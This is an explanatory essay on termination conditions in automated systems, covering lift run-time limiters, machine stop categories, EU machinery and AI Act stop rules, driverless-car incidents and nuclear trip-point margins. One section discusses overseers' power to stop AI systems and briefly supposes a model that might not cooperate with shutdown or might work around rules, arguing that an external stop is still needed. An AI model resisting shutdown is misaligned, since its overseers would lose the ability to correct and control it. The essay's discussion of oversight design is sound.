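# Termination conditions in automated systems: setting and enforcing limits, stop rules and resource caps

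## What a termination condition is

A termination condition is a rule that ends an automated process. A machine or program that runs unattended needs at least one, or it will continue until something breaks, the power fails or someone intervenes. Engineers write them for motors, reactors, trading systems and ordinary software, and more recently for AI agents. The details vary considerably by field, but the rules have the same few parts, and a passenger lift contains nearly all of them.

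Suppose someone gets in and presses the button for the fourth floor. Any of these events can end the journey:

- The car reaches the fourth floor and the controller stops it there.
- The car travels too far up or down the shaft and operates a limit switch.
- In a hydraulic lift, the fluid overheats and a temperature detector stops the machine.
- The motor has power but nothing moves, and a timer cuts the power.
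- The mains supply fails, or the supply to the control circuits does, and the brake closes by itself.
- Someone opens an emergency door into the shaft, and a switch on the door cuts the power.
- A maintenance worker standing in the pit presses a stop switch.

Most of the list comes from the 2014 edition of the European lift standard EN 81-20, found in the public library of SafetyCulture, a company that hosts inspection checklists. CEN's *Safety rules for the construction and installation of lifts* (2020) has replaced that edition, so the figures below illustrate how such a rule works but are not a guide to current requirements. The limit switches come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Electric Traction Lifts* (2000), which has also been superseded. As amended in 2012, it required switches that automatically stop the car from any speed it reaches in normal operation.

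### Five kinds of condition

A goal test checks whether the task is done, such as whether the fourth floor has been reached. Goal tests often check a stand-in for the real goal. A basic washing machine ends its programme after the last spin, whether or not the stain came out.

The limit switch and the temperature detector enforce limits on measured quantities, in this case position and temperature. The value at which a protective system acts is its trip point. The timer on the motor enforces a resource cap, which is a maximum on the time, steps, computation, memory or money a process uses. The brake and the door switch stop the lift when a required signal is lost, so the lift may move only while the supply is present and the door contact is closed. The switch in the pit gives a stop command, which comes from outside the process and needs no measurement.

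Washing machine faults fall into the same categories. Samsung's *What do the codes on my washing machine mean?* covers overflow and excess temperature, which are measured quantities, and lost communication between components, which is a missing signal. Bosch says its machines may abandon a programme when they detect a leak.

Some resource caps are certain to be reached, unlike other termination conditions. A goal may never be met, a temperature may never rise, a signal may never drop out, and an operator may never press the button. A time limit is always reached because time always passes. A cap on another resource is certain to be reached only if the process cannot avoid using that resource. For example, a cap on the number of steps does not stop a program stuck inside a single step.

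### The parts of a complete condition

A complete termination condition states what the system measures, the threshold, who or what checks it and how often, the action that follows, and what permits a restart. "Stop if the motor runs too long" is sensible but too vague to build or test. EN 81-20:2014 specifies nearly all of these elements for a motor run time limiter in four short clauses. The limiter applies to traction lifts, in which a motor turns a grooved wheel (the sheave) and the wheel's grip on the ropes moves the car.

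| Part | Motor run time limiter |
|---|---|
| What the system measures | Time during which the machine fails to turn after a start, or during which an obstacle holds the descending car or counterweight and the ropes slip on the sheave |
| Threshold | The smaller of 45 seconds and the normal full travel time plus 10 seconds; at least 20 seconds if full travel takes under 10 |
| Checker and frequency | The limiter itself; the clauses set no checking interval, but it must act within the threshold time |
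| Action | Cut the power to the machine and keep it off |
| Restart | Manual reset by a competent maintenance person |

A lift that takes 8 seconds to travel from bottom to top therefore gets a limit of 20 seconds, one that takes 25 gets 35, and one that takes 60 gets 45. The limiter must act within that time, so any delay between checks counts toward the limit.

Two further clauses add detail to the last row. The limiter must not prevent movement under inspection or emergency electrical operation, so a technician can still move a car that the limiter has stopped. The machine also need not stay stopped when power returns after a disconnection, so switching the mains off and on can apparently clear the trip without anyone having looked at the ropes. If the obstacle is still there, the limiter will trip again within 45 seconds, which may be why the committee accepted the gap.

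Other machines restart on their own. An Arçelik washing machine that has stopped because of low voltage resumes when the voltage recovers. The difference seems reasonable because the washing machine can measure the voltage, while a lift controller has no comparable way of detecting why the ropes slipped or whether they were damaged.

The action needs the same care. According to Whitegoods Help, a British appliance repair site, a modern washing machine checks its sensors throughout the cycle. When one of them gives an abnormal reading, the machine records the fault, and in many cases it also halts the cycle, shows an error code or does both. A code on its own is an alert, which notifies someone but doesn't end the process as a hard limit does. Some parts may need to keep running after the process ends. When a Samsung machine gets too hot, its fan runs until the washing has cooled to 55°C,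 and the door stays locked until then. The fan brings the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm.

### Spurious and missed stops

Any termination condition that depends on a measurement can fail in two ways: it can stop the system when nothing is wrong (a spurious stop), or fail to stop it when a stop is needed (a missed stop).

A cruder limiter might only time how long the motor runs. In a lift whose full journey normally takes 25 seconds, a heavy load and a weak supply might increase that to 28. If the engineer sets the limit at 26 seconds, the lift will sometimes strand passengers between floors when nothing is wrong. A limit of 35 seconds lets the slow journeys finish, but when the car jams, the ropes grind against the sheave for nine seconds longer before the power is cut. The 10-second margin in the European standard is a similar compromise.

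The trade-off has a simple general form. Let *x* be the measured value and *c* the trip point, and let the system stop whenever *x* exceeds *c*. Then

- the chance of a spurious stop is P(*x* > *c*, given that all is well);
- the chance of a missed stop is P(*x* ≤ *c*, given that something is wrong).

Raising *c* never increases the first probability and never decreases the second, and lowering *c* does the reverse. Moving the trip point therefore never improves both. If healthy and faulty values do not overlap, a trip point placed in the gap gives no errors of either kind. Engineers get closer to that case by measuring a quantity that separates the two more clearly. For example, if a lift has a 60-second journey and a 45-second limit, the crude limiter would halt every full trip. A limiter that senses whether the car is moving avoids this problem, because a healthy lift moves promptly whatever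 the height of the building.

Resource caps turn one of the two errors, the missed stop, into a late stop. A jammed car never arrives, but any finite time limit will eventually run out and trigger a stop. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on what happens during it.

A correct stop can easily be mistaken for a spurious one. Samsung describes the washing machine code for an unbalanced load as "not a fault". Nothing has broken, but the load really is unbalanced, and the machine correctly halts the spin for safety. A faulty sensor can also make a spurious stop look correct. Whitegoods Help warns that a code identifies the check that detected a problem, not necessarily the component that failed, so a machine that reports a bad water temperature may have a bad sensor and water at the right temperature.

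### Why a program's end cannot always be foreseen

Caps would matter less if someone could examine a process beforehand and tell whether it was going to finish. For computer programs, no general method can do this. The result goes back to a 1936 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, although Turing wrote about "circle-free" machines, which go on printing digits for ever, and the version about programs that halt came later. Tel Aviv University's *Methods for Proving Termination*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces part of the paper together with a 1965 letter to *The Computer Journal* from the computer scientist Christopher Strachey. Turing had once given Strachey a proof in a railway carriage, and Strachey had promptly forgotten it. The letter's replacement takes four steps:

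1. Suppose that a program T exists which takes any program as its input and always returns a correct verdict, either "finishes" or "runs for ever".
2. Write a new program P that begins by running T on P itself.
3. If the verdict is "finishes", P enters an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs for ever", P stops at once.
4. Either way the verdict on P is wrong. T was supposed to be right about every program, so T cannot exist.

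The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and if it takes no outside input and returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever. In principle, an observer could therefore always find out whether it will halt. This is of no practical use, because even 1,000 bits allow more than 10³⁰⁰ states. Restricting the length of the programs does not solve the problem either. The Tel Aviv slides adapt the same argument to show that a checker that is right about all programs and inputs shorter than a given length must itself be roughly that long or longer.

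The general remedy is a counter or clock outside the program. If a counter ends the run after a million steps, the run is certain to finish, provided each step does, even if nobody has analysed or understood the program. But when the counter runs out, it gives no indication of whether the program was stuck or one step from the answer.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but people routinely prove that particular programs finish. They usually do so by finding a whole number that falls at every step and cannot go below zero. Because that number can fall only finitely many times, the program must stop.

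Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, *m* and *n*, makes a convenient example. Put into plain words, the version in the slides is a loop of three lines:

```
repeat:
    if the two numbers are equal, stop and return that number
    if n is the larger, subtract m from it
    if m is the larger, subtract n from it
```

If *m* and *n* are unequal, the loop subtracts the smaller from the larger. Each subtraction lowers *m* + *n* by at least 1 and leaves both numbers positive, so the sum can never drop below 2 and the loop must end. Starting from 21 and 15, the pairs are (21, 15), (6, 15), (6, 9), (6, 3) and (3, 3), with sums of 36, 21, 15, 9 and 6, and the next pass returns 3.

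The proof also shows when the loop can fail to finish. If *n* starts at 0 and *m* at 5, the third line keeps subtracting 0 from 5, so the sum never falls and the loop never ends. Even when the loop is guaranteed to finish, it can take a long time. Given a trillion and 1, it needs almost a trillion subtractions. A time limit can therefore be worth having even on a program with a proof that it terminates.

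In *A large routine*, Wiedijk traces this technique to Turing's three-page paper of June 1949 about a program that calculates factorials by repeated addition. The program has one loop inside another, and the inner count restarts each time the outer one advances, so neither count is enough by itself. Turing used a weighted sum, 2⁸⁰(*n* − *r*) + 2⁴⁰(*r* − *s*) + *k*, in which *r* tracks the outer loop, *s* the inner loop and *k* the position in the program. The weights are so large that one step of the outer loop outweighs any reset of the inner one.

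Finding such a number can take ingenuity even for a very short program. Another loop in the Tel Aviv slides halves *x* if it is even, replaces it with 3*x* + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. Starting from 7, *x* goes to 22, 11, 34, 17 and 52, and eventually reaches 1. Because *x* sometimes rises, it cannot serve as the falling number. Someone who has to run the loop without a proof would do well to add a counter.

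### The loop of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing and using tools. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, sends it the task and a description of the tools. The model then either requests a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command, or replies in text alone. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this design for OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic documents essentially the same one for Claude Code.

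Nobody can fix the number of passes in advance, because each choice depends on what the previous tool returned. In Anthropic's worked example, the user asks the model to fix failing tests. Over four passes, the model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, and reports success. It would have needed more passes if the edit hadn't worked. Anthropic says a simple question about which files are present takes two or three passes, and a complex change to a codebase takes dozens of tool calls. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of calls before replying to the user.

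The loop also lacks a number that must fall. The nearest candidate is the space left in the context window (the most text the model can consider at once), which shrinks as results accumulate. But both Codex and Claude Code condense the older part of the conversation when the window fills up, which frees up space. The run normally ends when the model decides to stop requesting tools. That works as a goal test only if the model judges its progress correctly, and Bolin notes that the final message can be a follow-up question to the user rather than a report of a finished task. Anthropic warns that without a limit in the harness, a request as loose as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

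## What the system does when it stops, and who can stop it

When a lift's run time limiter trips, it cuts the power and the brake closes. Nothing more needs to happen, because a lift car held by its brake is in a safe state. Many other systems need power to reach a safe state or to stay in one. Whoever writes a termination condition for such a system also has to decide how it should stop and who can order it to stop.

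### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers sort machine stops into three categories, numbered according to IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes the same three categories in the American standard NFPA 79.

| Stop category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
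| 0 | The power goes off at once, and brakes or friction end the motion | Off |
| 1 | The controller brings the machine to rest, then cuts the power | Off |
| 2 | The controller brings the machine to rest and keeps it there | On |

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a metal casting at 1.5 metres per second when someone steps too close. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power and every joint brakes as fast as it can. The joints may slow at different rates, so the arm can leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns. It may swing the casting into something the path would have avoided.

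In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm along its path and lose power once it stands still. According to a manual for one ABB robot controller, ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, category 1 is the default for a stop in automatic mode, and the power goes off after about one second. An arm that slowed evenly from 1.5 metres per second over that whole second would travel another 75 centimetres. In a category 2 stop, according to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the arm also keeps to its path, but the motors stay on so it can resume from where it paused.

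The casting adds a difficulty because the categories concern the power to whatever moves the machine, and the gripper may or may not share that supply. A spring-closed gripper keeps its hold with the power off, but a suction cup that depends on an electric vacuum pump lets go soon after the pump stops. If one switch feeds both the joints and the pump, a category 0 stop drops the casting, possibly on the person who stepped too close. A second electricity supply for the pump would prevent that, but the casting could still fall in a general power cut. A spring-closed gripper solves both problems. A category 1 stop solves neither, because it also ends with the power off, and the brakes must then carry the weight of the arm and the casting.

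IEC 60204-1 allows only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, and the engineer chooses between them by assessing the risks of the particular machine. The motor maker JVL reproduces the clause in its manual *Emergency stop considerations*. Category 2 is unsuitable in the event of danger, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*. This is probably because category 2 leaves the motor powered, so a drive fault could still make it move, perhaps while someone is reaching in to free a trapped hand.

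The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends largely on how far the engineer can trust the controller. A category 1 stop needs working electronics throughout braking, which is presumably why Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. If the controller is sound and a sudden stop would throw the load about, category 1 is usually better. For stops in general, Schneider Electric also includes the machine's functional needs in the assessment, and these are the reason to use category 2. For example, a packing robot that waits for a late carton forty times an hour does not need to power down each time.

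### The European rules for machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes stopping a legal requirement. It applies from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then. Older summaries may give 14 January, the date first published, which a correction changed in July 2023. A paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, written after further amendments in July 2026, still gives 20 January.

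The stopping rules are in section 1.2.4 of Annex III. The section sorts stops by purpose, whereas the IEC categories sort them by what happens to the power:

- **Normal stop.** Every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete halt. Each workstation needs one too, though it may stop only some of the machine's functions if that is enough to make it safe. Once the machine or its hazardous functions have stopped, the power to the relevant motors must go off.
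- **Operational stop.** If the work requires the power to stay on, as in a category 2 stop, the machine must monitor the stop and maintain it.
- **Emergency stop.** The machine needs at least one emergency device that people can see, recognise and reach quickly. It must end the hazardous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks.

The qualification about additional risks allows for category 1. An emergency stop that takes half a second longer but keeps the casting away from a bystander can comply. The Regulation also allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary. For instance, rollers that have caught someone's sleeve may need to open as well as stop turning.

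Stop controls take priority over start controls. If one worker holds the start button while another presses stop, the machine must stop. The emergency stop must also work in every operating mode, including maintenance modes in which a guard is open.

The restart rules are stricter than the ordinary meaning of "release the button" suggests. An emergency stop and the restart after it go like this:

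1. Someone presses the button. The device must not be able to latch without also sending the stop command.
2. The person lets go. The button stays engaged, and so does the stop command.
3. Someone deliberately disengages the button, typically by twisting or pulling it. The machine still does not move.
4. Someone operates the start control, and only then does the machine run.

Separating the last two steps protects anyone inside the machine when a colleague resets the button from outside. After other stops, a machine in automatic mode may restart on its own, provided this does not create a hazard. The same reasoning applies to the Arçelik washing machine that resumes when its voltage recovers, although household appliances have their own legislation.

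Stopping one machine can be useless or even harmful if connected machines keep running. When a press halts but the conveyor feeding it does not, parts pile up against the closed press. Section 1.2.4 therefore requires that the stop controls on machines that work together, including the emergency stops, be able to stop all related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. Other equipment should keep running if it helps the system reach a safe state, such as an extractor that clears fumes from the press or the fan that cools an overheated Samsung washing machine.

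The section also says that emergency stops must back up other safeguards and can't replace them, so a manufacturer can't leave a blade exposed and rely on a stop button beside it. Machines that don't need an emergency stop include hand-held machines and any machine on which it would not lessen the risk, for example because it would stop the machine no faster than the normal control.

#### The remote supervisor

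The Regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck in a warehouse or a quarry. Section 3.2.4 provides for a supervisor who watches from a distance, though not necessarily continuously. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, and alerts about dangerous situations that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

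The supervisor's powers are deliberately limited to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state. They can't use this function to drive it about or take over its work. The permitted actions must be available only while the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or through a camera, and while the machine's protective devices are working.

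This condition makes sense for starting and moving, but it is odd for stopping. Read literally, it means that a supervisor whose camera picture freezes also loses the stop command, just when a cautious person would most want it. The drafters may have relied on another rule, which requires the machine to carry out its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor is giving orders. Section 1.2.4 would not completely fill the gap either, because it does not apply to a mobile machine's travelling function, which has its own requirements for braking and for lost signals.

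### When standing still is unsafe

These rules suit a factory, where engineers can arrange the floor so that a stationary machine harms nobody. Engineers cannot arrange a public road this way, and a car that stops abruptly in a tunnel may cause the collision its designers hoped to avoid.

Designers of automated vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition". The engineering body SAE International defines it in J3016 (2021), the usual source of vocabulary for automated driving, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. It is called "minimal" because some risk remains. A car might reach this condition by stopping in its lane, or by leaving traffic and parking at the roadside.

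The car can stop in its lane or drive to the roadside, options that resemble stop categories 0 and 1. Stopping in the lane requires little sensing or steering, but other vehicles may hit the car there. The roadside is generally safer, but the car has to drive there despite the fault or damage that prompted the stop. The better choice depends on the traffic and on what has gone wrong, and the car's software may assess either incorrectly.

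#### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to the order suspending Cruise's permits, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued later that month, the Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped completely. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, travelling about 20 feet (6 metres) and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. Cruise described the second movement as an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition.

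In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told the US road safety regulator that, after some collisions, the system could try to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of her.

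Pulling over after a minor collision is a reasonable rule, and on a busy road it may well prevent a second crash. The system failed because it applied the rule without locating the pedestrian. The first stop had already put the car in the best state available, and moving off was in effect a restart. Under the machinery rules, an automatic restart is acceptable only if it creates no hazard, and a restart by a car that has just hit something it cannot identify does not meet that test. Waiting would have blocked a lane. On a motorway at night, waiting would be more dangerous, so a rule that the car must always stay put after a collision would also lead to injuries.

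#### Waymo, December 2025

Two years later, driverless cars from another company, Waymo, had the opposite problem in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

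Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Occasionally a car sends a request for someone to confirm the safest choice before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a burst of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

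Waiting for confirmation at an unfamiliar junction is a good safe state for one car on a quiet evening, but a poor one for hundreds of cars at once in a city where fire engines need to get through. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars and reported that tow truck operators spent hours removing stopped cars. According to a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped cars were blocking one another, so freeing one could require moving another first.

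Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they pause less at junctions where the traffic lights are out. This will probably reduce unnecessary stops, but it also removes some human checks that the company once thought worthwhile. Waymo's account omits how many cars got stuck and for how long. It also omits the failure of mobile phone networks, which Axios reported, so the backlog may not be the whole explanation.

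#### Aircraft

Unlike a car, an airliner in flight has no stationary safe state, and shutting down its automatic controls when a fault appears may give the pilots a second problem to deal with. Its critical systems have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, usually because a duplicate takes over. A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine, for example, flies on to a suitable airport and lands.

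The right response to a fault during take-off can change within a second. Before each take-off, the crew work out a decision speed, V1. If an engine fails below that speed, the pilot can brake and stop on the remaining runway. Above it, an aircraft that brakes may run off the end, so the pilot takes off on the other engine and comes back to land.

When an aircraft lands automatically in fog, the safe response to a fault can depend on its height. The crew of an aircraft with a fail-operational landing system use an alert height, commonly 100 or 200 feet above the runway. If one of the duplicated parts fails above that height, they normally abandon the landing and climb away. If the same part fails below it, they normally continue, because the remaining parts can complete the landing and a sudden change of plan close to the ground is less safe. A termination condition for such a system needs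 to include the stage of the operation as well as the fault.

### People's power to stop AI systems

The systems discussed so far have been physical, and it is fairly clear what it means for them to be at rest. European law extends the idea to AI systems that may have no moving parts. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, a legal class that includes software for sorting job applications and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products.

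Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to supply such a system in a form that lets its overseers intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A neighbouring provision lets them disregard, override or reverse a particular output, so an overseer who doubts one result need not shut down the whole system. Both powers apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves the provider some room to argue about what a given system needs.

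The Act does not specify the safe state for each kind of system, and for software it can be surprising. Suppose a program is scoring 900 job applications, and an overseer stops it after 400 because the scores look biased. If a second program automatically rejects every applicant without a score by midnight, the stop harms the remaining 500 people. A safe halt here means holding all the rejections, including those based on the first 400 scores, until someone has looked at them. The machinery rule about linked equipment applies almost word for word.

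None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the necessary technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

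Systems already on the market before the first of these dates are exempt from the rules unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment program that a private company launches in November 2027 and never substantially modifies could therefore run for years without the stop procedure that Article 14 describes.

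The July amendments stopped the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery, to avoid two overlapping sets of requirements. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of a robot arm with an AI safety component must therefore meet the ordinary stopping rules from January 2027 and the AI oversight rules up to a year and a half later.

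A coding agent that works in a company's files will usually fall outside the rules for high-risk systems, since acting without supervision does not by itself put a system in that category. Who can stop such an agent depends on what its developer and user build. Some developers also try to shape how the model responds to being stopped. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown under the draft. They must also fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

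THE Journal noted that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the 37-page document is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards. There is therefore no evidence yet about whether models trained on it will comply.

An external stop is still necessary even if a model reliably accepts shutdown. Relying on the model to shut down resembles relying on the controller in a category 1 stop. It allows an orderly finish but depends on the component that may be at fault. Ending the process from outside resembles a category 0 stop. It works without the model's cooperation but may leave work half-finished. An operator would want both and would rely on the external stop.

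### Whether a person can react in time

A stop button helps only if someone can use it before the harm occurs. The condition is simple to write down:

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

The first three terms depend on the person and the fourth on the machine. The arm with the casting moves at 1.5 metres per second, so it reaches someone standing a metre away in about two-thirds of a second. A colleague who takes one second to react and another to reach the button will press it too late to prevent the injury, even if the arm then stops instantly. Pressing it may still limit the injury or prevent a second one. Preventing the first injury requires a fence, or a sensor that stops the arm automatically, which is why the law treats emergency stops as a backup.

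A longer warning helps if the system can keep working while it waits. UN Regulation No. 157 (2021) covers cars that keep their lane automatically while the driver attends to something else. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a request and generally keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins stopping on its own, unless there is a severe fault. At 130 kilometres per hour, it travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds, and the driver has enough time only because the automation can still handle that stretch of road.

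A remote supervisor has less information to act on. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian for about six metres at no more than 7 miles per hour. If the car accelerated steadily, this took roughly four seconds. To prevent most of the dragging, a remote worker would have needed to be watching that car already, recognise from the camera images what had happened, and send a command that arrived almost at once. A company with hundreds of cars and far fewer staff can't rely on this.

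The number of staff also limits how quickly anyone answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, few cars wait. If a power cut raises the rate to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute and holds 600 requests after half an hour. A car that joins the queue then waits 15 minutes for an answer. Staffing that is ample on an ordinary day is too small when one event makes all the cars ask for help at once. Waymo's backlog seems to have formed this way.

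Even with enough time, an overseer who has watched a system give a thousand correct answers may approve the next one without really checking it. Article 14 calls this tendency automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness probably helps a little, but it does nothing for a person who has four seconds to respond, and it may not do much for someone in their eighth hour of approvals.

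Software agents make the timing harder still, since a single command can delete a folder or send an email faster than anyone can read it. A stop command afterwards prevents the next action but doesn't bring the folder back. One remedy is for the harness to wait for a person's approval before such actions. This removes the time pressure, because *t*(harm) doesn't start until the person has answered. But an agent that needs approval for every step will often be waiting, and its overseer will soon approve things by habit. It makes more sense to save approvals for actions that nobody can undo and that can safely wait, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If waiting would do harm, as it did at the dark junctions in San Francisco, the system needs an automatic response designed in advance.

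## Setting the threshold

Safety engineers set the threshold for an automatic stop by starting from the value at which harm occurs, then subtracting margins for measurement error and for any further rise before the stop takes effect. A threshold chosen only because it is a little above normal readings keeps spurious stops rare, but it may trigger the stop too late to prevent harm.

The nuclear industry has written the method down in unusual detail. In the mid-1970s, US plants reported large numbers of trip points that had moved outside their permitted range, because the people who set them had not allowed enough for instrument drift between calibrations. ISA, a professional society for measurement and control, describes in *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000) how the industry responded by writing a standard.

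### Working back from the harm

For a quantity that becomes dangerous as it rises, such as pressure, the method has five steps:

1. Find the safety limit, beyond which a barrier that holds in radioactive material might fail.
2. Set an analytical limit below it. This comes from an analysis of possible accidents. If protection starts by this value, the process will peak before it reaches the safety limit, even allowing for slow valves and control rods.
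3. Subtract an allowance for measurement error. The result is the limiting trip point, the highest setting anyone should use.
4. Subtract a further margin to get the nominal trip point, which is the value technicians actually set.
5. Check that normal operation stays comfortably below it.

For a quantity that becomes dangerous as it falls, such as a water level, the engineer adds the allowances instead.

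*Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (Arnholt, 2011) works through an example for the B&W mPower, a small reactor that its developers later abandoned. The figures are typical values and don't describe a real plant. Pressures are in psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), and 1,047 psig is about 72 bar.

| Value | How Arnholt obtains it | psig |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical limit | Accident analysis | 1,047.0 |
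| Limiting trip point | Subtract 31.4 for measurement error | 1,015.6 |
| Nominal trip point | Subtract a further 55.0 as margin | 960.6 |

### Why independent errors are not simply added

The 31.4 psi allowance combines seven possible errors:

| Source of error | Size (psi, either way) |
|---|---|
| Heat, humidity, radiation and vibration around the sensor | 27.50 |
| Drift between calibrations | 13.75 |
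| Tolerance left after calibration | 5.50 |
| Accuracy of the sensor | 2.75 |
| Accuracy of the digital protection system | 1.10 |
| Test equipment | 0.69 |
| Power supply | 0.55 |

These add up to 51.8 psi, but the total would be that large only if all seven errors were at their largest and in the same direction at once. Usually some raise the reading and others lower it, so they partly cancel.

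The square of the sum of two errors, *x* and *y*, is *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*². If the errors are independent and each averages zero, the positive and negative values of *xy* cancel on average, which leaves only the squares. Independent errors of 3 and 4 therefore combine to √(9 + 16) = 5, rather than 7. The same calculation on all seven errors gives √985 = 31.4 psi. Each error in the table is a band that should contain about 95% of cases, and so is the combined figure.

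Because the errors are squared, the largest one mostly determines the total. Halving the error from the sensor's surroundings would cut the total to 20.4 psi, while halving the drift would cut it only to 29.0 psi. Removing the three smallest errors would still leave 31.4 psi. An engineer who wants a tighter trip point should therefore start by moving or shielding the sensor.

The saving depends on the errors being independent. If a hot room both disturbs the sensor and speeds up its drift, the two errors tend to occur together. Arnholt's method adds such errors before squaring, which here would raise the total to 41.7 psi and lower the limiting trip point to 1,005.3. The method adds a bias, an error that always has the same sign, in full. The example assumes no biases and no dependent errors. On a real plant, that assumption would need checking before anyone relied on the 31.4 psi figure.

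### What the margin costs

If the errors follow a bell curve, a channel set at exactly 1,015.6 psig has roughly a 2% chance of reading so low that the true pressure passes 1,047 psig before the channel trips. Under the same assumption, the extra 55 psi makes this chance negligible, but few plants have enough data to know how often very large errors occur.

Arnholt says the margin is there to cover rounding and to avoid spurious trips. The second reason is puzzling, because for a rising pressure the margin lowers the trip point, which makes spurious trips more likely.

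The example gives no normal pressure, so suppose that the highest reading on an ordinary day averages 900 psig, with a standard deviation of 20 and a bell-shaped spread. The cost of the margin would then look like this:

| Margin (psi) | Trip point (psig) | One spurious stop about every |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 980.6 | 98 years |
| 45 | 970.6 | 13 years |
| 55 | 960.6 | 2 years |
| 65 | 950.6 | 6 months |
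| 75 | 940.6 | 7 weeks |

Near the chosen setting, each extra psi of margin raises the rate of spurious stops by about 18% and adds protection against an error that is already very unlikely. Given these invented figures, I expect most engineers would choose a smaller margin.

But the margin can't be zero, because technicians test the channel only from time to time and it can drift between tests. In the example, a channel that is working properly may trip up to 15.1 psi away from its setting. If the margin is smaller than that, drift can push the trip point above the limiting value. The diagram at the end of the report's example misprints the margin as 5.5 psig instead of 55. Anyone who used that figure would set the trip at 1,010.1, and drift could then take it to 1,025.2, nearly 10 psi above the limiting value.

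### Current US guidance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses the 2018 edition of the ISA standard in Regulatory Guide 1.105, revision 4, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). ISA now lists that edition as reaffirmed in 2025. Plants may use another method if they can justify it. Arnholt used the previous revision of the guide, from 1999, but the main arithmetic would be similar today.

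The 2018 standard is more explicit about where the error figures come from. For each random error, the engineer must estimate, with 95% confidence, a band that covers 95% of cases. If there are too few measurements, the engineer must use a bounding value and record the reasons for it.

The NRC also describes a long-running discussion about drift. If a manufacturer specifies drift of 0.25% of the instrument's span per six months and the instrument stays in service for 24 months, adding the drift for the four periods gives 1%, while combining the four values as independent errors gives 0.5%. The lower figure suits an instrument that drifts randomly, but it would be too low for one that drifts in the same direction each period, such as one with a slowly weakening spring.

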